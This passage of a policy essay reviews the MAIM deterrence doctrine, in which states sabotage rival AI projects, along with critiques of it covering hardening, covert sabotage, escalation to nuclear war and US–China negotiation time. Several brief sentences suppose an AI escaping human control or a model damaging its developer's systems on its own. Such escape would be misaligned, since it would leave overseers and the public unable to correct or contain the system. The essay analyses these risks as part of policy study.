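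An agreed rule could lower the risk of war. A state that knows the rule can avoid breaking it, and inspectors can confirm a violation before anyone acts. Brundage also wants a range of penalties with a clear trigger for each, so governments could try other options before using force. Striking a nuclear power would still be extremely dangerous, even if it had broken a rule it had accepted. But fewer attacks would happen by mistake, and the target would have had fair warning.

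MAIM with verification and enforcement would look much like Brundage's proposal. The main difference is that Brundage would have states agree on standards before they threaten force, while Hendrycks and Khoja start with the ability to sabotage and expect standards to follow.

The shortage of time helps Hendrycks and Khoja's case. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate and carry out, and he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right about both, states may have dangerous AI before they have any standards to enforce. Hendrycks and Khoja at least offer a plan for that period, although any sabotage then would be the kind Brundage warns against.

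### Rival ways to avert an attack

Mueller considers how a government could avert an attack on its own AI projects. He describes three approaches:

- **Protect and preempt:** make an attack unlikely to succeed, mostly through defenses but possibly by striking the rival's means of attack first.
- **Threaten and respond:** make an attack too costly by threatening to retaliate.
- **Reassure and reward:** make peace more attractive to the rival, for example by sharing technology or being open about AI development.

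Each approach has weaknesses. Defenses cost money up front, and an attacker can look for gaps in them. The threat of retaliation is credible against a bombardment but less so against sabotage that nobody can trace. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly sacrifice its weaker program to stop the leader's. Reassurance takes time, since reputations change slowly and other governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Mueller expects states to combine the three.

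Mazarr combines protection with reassurance in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would pledge not to attack China's AI progress, improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and prepare society to recover from AI-related disasters. Mazarr admits pledges alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He relies more on resilience, and on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. No single moment would then give one country the chance to dominate the others.

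Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change this, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to be that kind of threshold. Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads show a continuous rise, as Mazarr would expect, but one so steep that a rival might find it almost as alarming as a sudden jump.

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy depends less on how AI develops. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

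Washington could do much of this without waiting for Beijing, so it is easier to start than a new system of inspections. But it would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence that escapes human control, and resilience might not help much against one. Mazarr's strategy includes work on AI alignment and control, but it too would let the race continue. MAIM is the only one of these three strategies that tries to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. People who think loss of control is likely therefore have a reason to prefer MAIM that is unrelated to great-power relations.

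### The dispute over hardening

Hendrycks and colleagues argue against hardening AI projects. They draw an analogy with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Mazarr instead wants the United States to hide, disperse, duplicate and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it with a first strike. Mueller adds that most protective measures should not frighten a rival much, because they provide little offensive military power.

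Both sides appeal to the Cold War, when stability depended on leaving cities exposed and protecting retaliatory weapons. They disagree about which of these a datacenter resembles. Hendrycks and colleagues see a datacenter about to produce superintelligence as the threat, so protecting it is like building a missile defense that lets its owner attack without fear of retaliation. Mazarr sees it as more like a retaliatory weapon, because a rival has less reason to strike first if the strike would fail. A datacenter could fit either description, since the same chips can run a shopping service one month and train a dangerous model the next.

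An attack is worthwhile if pB is greater than C, where p is the chance that it succeeds, B is the value to the attacker of stopping its rival, and C is what the attacker would lose by attacking, including through any retaliation. If B is ten times C, hardening has to push the chance of success below 10% to deter the attack. If a cyberattack would lose the attacker so little that B is a hundred times C, the chance has to fall below 1%. Mueller likewise warns that defenses deter poorly when an attacker would lose very little by attacking. Hardening should therefore deter missile strikes more than it deters hacking.

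Strengthening security could also be dangerous while the work is under way. Hendrycks says in the podcast by Frazier and colleagues that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years and make the situation less stable. A rival that expected to lose its chance to interfere might attack before the work was finished. Mazarr's advice is safer for a country that has already protected its AI projects than for one that is just starting to protect them.

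Deliberate vulnerability would also be hard to arrange. The American AI industry is large, mostly privately owned and full of duplicate parts, so Mueller doubts that the government could easily leave it exposed enough to reassure a rival. Weak security also helps other intruders. Hendrycks says that China could follow nearly everything the leading American laboratories do by exploiting an undisclosed flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging program. Terrorists, whom he and his co-authors want to keep away from dangerous AI, could use the same flaw if they found it.

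Brundage thinks an agreed minimum level of security is possible, perhaps covering the five to ten most capable AI projects. The United States and China would both benefit from keeping these projects' systems away from criminals and smaller states, just as each generally prefers the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded. But such a minimum would be hard to reconcile with MAIM, because many protections that stop a thief from copying a model would also make it harder for a rival government to sabotage the model.

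## Would states attack, and would sabotage become war?

The case for MAIM is strongest if governments are likely to attack rival AI projects even without it, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and work led by RAND researcher Zachary Burdette at the low end.

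### Which states would have reason to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race for AGI could lead states to war. They assumed rapid progress towards AGI would continue and studied its political consequences. Their framework has four variables: the shift in power a state expects, how well preventive measures would work, what downsides they would have, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands from a stronger rival.

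They applied this framework to three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war, and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also judged that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this comparison from preventive wars to preventive attacks.

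A passage quoted in *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), helps explain why the probability is low. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed four things at once: that a rival's AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, that force could prevent it, and that using force would not start a general war that ruined them anyway. If leaders had a 50% chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, the chance of holding all four would be only about 6%. The true figure could be higher, because a leader alarmed enough to believe the first may find the others easier to accept.

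The finding about monopolies fits poorly with the usual MAIM scenario, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader to prevent a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider this less likely than an attack by a state that already has AGI. Such a state may be more likely to attack because it would feel strong enough to do so and would have a valuable lead to protect. If the United States reached AGI first and then sabotaged Chinese projects to stay ahead, it would be enforcing the kind of dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent. It could still use MAIM's language about destabilizing projects to justify the attack.

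Burdette and Demelash had to reason from incentives because there are no earlier AGI races to count. Their conclusion also concerns military action, and there could be a good deal of covert sabotage even if war is unlikely. The theory of why states fight suggests that the likelihood of war and that of sabotage could differ greatly.

### Why sabotage is more tempting than war

War is costly enough that two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies James Fearon's 1995 account of why they sometimes fail. Each state has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may also be unable to bind itself to keep a promise once it becomes stronger.

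A simple example shows how the second problem could lead to an attack. Suppose two evenly matched states are competing over something worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Fighting now is worth 30 to the state that is behind in AI (half of 100, minus 20 in damage). If it expects its rival's AGI to leave it with only 10 later, it does better by fighting now. A promise to leave it at least 30 would avert the war, but only if the rival would still keep that promise after winning the race.

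Nuclear weapons change the result. If war would subtract 200 from the state's payoff, fighting is worth −150, which is worse than losing everything. If covert sabotage subtracts only 2 and has a one-in-five chance of preserving an even split, it is worth 16, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Nuclear weapons can therefore deter war without deterring sabotage, as long as the saboteur expects the victim to hold back. With these invented numbers, a 4% chance that sabotage would lead to nuclear war makes doing nothing the better choice.

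Patell and Guest explain why a promise of restraint would be hard to believe. The gains from dominating everyone else could far exceed any penalty for breaking it. A government's intentions can also change when new leaders take office or current ones are tempted by power. But they think partial reassurance could be enough. A rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other governments. If the rival has all three doubts, Washington needs only to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack.

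### Whether a nuclear power needs to strike first

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues argues that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not enable a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to those of China, South Korea and the United States. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country in its position would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has been unable to force it to give up its weapons despite having a far larger arsenal and economy.

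To escape this situation, a state would need either a nearly perfect missile defense or a first strike that destroyed almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons. Such a strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even with only 1,000 independent steps, each working 99.9% of the time, the whole operation would work only about 37% of the time. Fearon argues that even a very intelligent system could not estimate the real odds with much confidence, because the necessary test data would not exist.

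He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. In a conventional war, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers, the weaker side can keep raising the risk of nuclear war, so which side cares more matters a great deal. A state fighting for its survival is therefore hard to coerce, with or without AGI. If its leaders understand this, they have much less reason to attack a rival's datacenters.

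Fearon's argument doesn't address the other motive for MAIM, which is the fear that an AI system will threaten security by acting on its own. He says he has no considered view on such systems. A nuclear arsenal that can deter a government may not deter a system that has escaped that government's control. A state could therefore accept everything Fearon says about conquest and still want to stop a foreign project because it feared an accident.

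He also accepts that AGI could weaken a nuclear arsenal before its owner had time to adapt, but he doubts that a leader would launch a planned first strike even then. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

### What leaders would have to believe

Even if Fearon is right, Mueller worries about what leaders believe. He cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, when strategic desperation led it into a disastrous attack, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race. But a frightened government still has to decide that attacking would help. Mueller points out that hostility between states is common but rarely leads to war, because deterrence usually works. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, since the losses they would bring are obvious. Smaller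 attacks are harder to deter because the likely losses and risks look smaller.

The United States can influence what its rivals believe. Mueller advises it not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate and a much larger voice than the government.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government would become certain enough to act. It would have to accept that superintelligence is possible in theory and be highly confident that a particular rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from it. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. China could also probably steal an American model, which might be less dangerous and would narrow the gap between the two countries without destroying anything.

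These doubts apply more to missile strikes than to hacking. A government can order a covert operation on a suspicion too weak to justify a war, particularly if it thinks it can deny responsibility. Wildeford and Delaney give good reasons to expect few open attacks, but their case that states would also avoid sabotage is weaker.

### What is known of Chinese views

The available evidence does not show that the Chinese government is preparing for a fight over superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the evidence on its investments supports the view that it is racing to AGI. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence,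 it has little reason to sabotage American projects, but it could also be taken by surprise and react in a hurry.

Chinese military researchers have taken American AI seriously for longer than this might suggest. Patell and Guest quote a study of how they reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. The military researchers "consistently drew connections" between the company's capabilities and American state power. A promise from Washington that private laboratories were working independently might therefore do little to reassure Beijing.

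In 2025 China published a global action plan that proposed international cooperation on developing and regulating AI. NIPP (2026), an American institute that studies defense policy, doubts that such cooperation would tame the rivalry, arguing that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) is more hopeful, reporting that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

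Public plans and summits are weak evidence of what either government would do in a crisis, because preparations for sabotage would be secret and a government can support cooperation while preparing for it to fail. But the plans and summits do count against treating a Chinese attack as the default. They are more consistent with a Chinese government that might become alarmed later than with one that has already decided to stop American AI by force.

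### Whether sabotage would stay covert

When sabotage is hard to trace, the victim has no clear target for retaliation, and its government may face little public pressure to respond. But the uncertainty can also lead the victim to choose the wrong response. In crisis exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants faced a major cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI agent or another source. They stressed that they needed to identify the attacker quickly to choose the right response.

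Sabotage of an AI laboratory could present the same problem. If a model began damaging its developer's computers, the government might have to decide whether a foreign state had tampered with it or the model was acting on its own. If the government mistook an accident for sabotage, it might retaliate against a state that had done nothing.

The campaign against Iran's nuclear program shows both the appeal and the limits of covert sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm had been damaging Iranian centrifuges with no obvious cause before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially taken responsibility. Stuxnet did not start a war, but it did not end Iran's nuclear program either, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

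Israel began a large air campaign against Iranian nuclear and military targets on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Nobody could mistake these attacks for technical faults. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting, and on June 23 it attacked an American air base in Qatar after giving advance warning. The warning suggests that Iran wanted to retaliate publicly against the United States without provoking a larger American attack. A ceasefire followed on June 24.

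A supporter of MAIM could point out that even open strikes on a prized program did not lead to unlimited war that June. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so this is weak evidence about strikes on China or the United States. The Iranian case also suggests that an attacker whose sabotage only delays a program may later consider something more violent. That took 15 years with Iran, but a government might face the same choice within months if AI progress were fast enough.

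### What better cyber defense would do

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another way MAIM could escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues treat missile strikes as a last resort, but this works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to milder attacks. A well-funded project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software. Better surveillance and physical security could also keep saboteurs out. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a rival could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes.

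This could happen well before cyber defenses are perfect, because an attacker has to do enough damage to a particular project, which is harder than causing some damage somewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have seldom had a very large effect, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. A state with weak hackers could lose its milder options before a more capable state did, and might then threaten missile strikes on a project that the more capable state could still stop quietly.

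They admit that nobody knows whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. If it helps attackers more, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder will remain usable for longer. The argument that states will inevitably resort to missiles then fails, though the ordinary risks of sabotage remain.

MAIM might also become harder to enforce as AI develops. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. Destroying a few large datacenters would then achieve less. A state determined to preserve MAIM would have to attack more targets, find new ways to disrupt research, or accept that its threat no longer worked.

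Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a more cautious conclusion than critics or defenders of MAIM usually do. They do not conclude that governments should reject deterrence, because an uncontrolled race could also lead to nuclear war and they say they cannot determine which course carries the higher risk. Evidence of escalation risk under MAIM is therefore not enough to show that MAIM increases the total risk.

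### What Delaney's estimates imply

Delaney is one of the few writers to put a number on MAIM as a forecast. He gives it about a 25% chance of being right, which he gets by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

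The same figures imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 100% − 70% | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 70% × 40% | 28% |
| China's attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 70% × 60% × 60% | about 25% |
| China's attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down | 70% × 60% × 40% | about 17% |

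The 17% is inferred from Delaney's figures and is not a forecast of war. An American government that refused to back down could instead impose sanctions, retaliate with a limited cyberattack, or move its AI projects into protected underground sites. If one in four such cases led to war, the risk of war would rise by about 4 percentage points. If half did, it would rise by about 8.

Delaney's 25% is better understood as the chance that Chinese attacks delay AI by six months or more and also persuade the United States to stop racing. He describes it as the chance that MAIM slows AI by that much, but his second step already includes that delay. On his definition, the attacks cause the delay in both of the last two outcomes, which have a combined probability of 42%.

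The branches don't capture every path to war. An attack that delayed American AI by only three months would fall into the 28% branch, but it could still provoke retaliation. Delaney also multiplies the figures as if they were largely independent, while noting that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. If China predicted that response accurately, most attacks would happen when Washington was likely to back down, and the 17% would be too high. Delaney notes that Washington might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

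The result depends most on how the United States would respond. If the chance that the United States backs down were 80% instead of 60%, the last branch would shrink from 17% to about 8%, and if it were 40%, the branch would grow to about 25%. Delaney thinks Washington would be more willing to settle if China offered to limit its own AI development too. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, he expects the United States would probably escalate.

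His estimates are one person's expectations about one pair of countries. Because they don't compare a world in which governments adopt MAIM as policy with one in which they don't, the estimates can't show how much of the danger comes from the doctrine. But they do suggest that anyone who finds MAIM's success plausible should also take the dangerous failure seriously.

### How much time remains to negotiate

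*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a race between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the scenario predicts such a race without endorsing it. In the story, China steals an advanced American model, and the American president authorizes cyberattacks on China's leading AI project in response. The attacks do little damage because China has already concentrated and secured much of its computing power. American officials later consider physical attacks on Chinese datacenters.

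The scenario illustrates how better defenses could push a government towards missiles, but it is not independent evidence that this would happen, because its authors chose each event. It also shows sabotage starting as retaliation for theft, without any agreed doctrine, which supports the claim that governments might attack without MAIM.

In *AI 2027*, AI systems surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. On that timetable, the United States and China would have less than 13 months from early December 2026 to negotiate an agreement. They only recently agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI, and past arms control agreements often took years to negotiate.

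The two governments would therefore probably not have a full inspection system before the most dangerous period began. They might still manage smaller steps, such as a hotline for suspected sabotage or a shared understanding of which attacks would bring a military response. A government that thought it would soon be unable to stop a rival would have less time to check its intelligence or wait for talks to succeed.

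Short timelines do not necessarily make an attack more likely. Beijing would first have to notice what was happening, decide that it threatened China's survival, and agree on a response. If AI advanced too quickly, Beijing might not do all this in time. The pressure to attack should be greatest when a government has enough time to recognize the danger and prepare an attack but not enough to negotiate.
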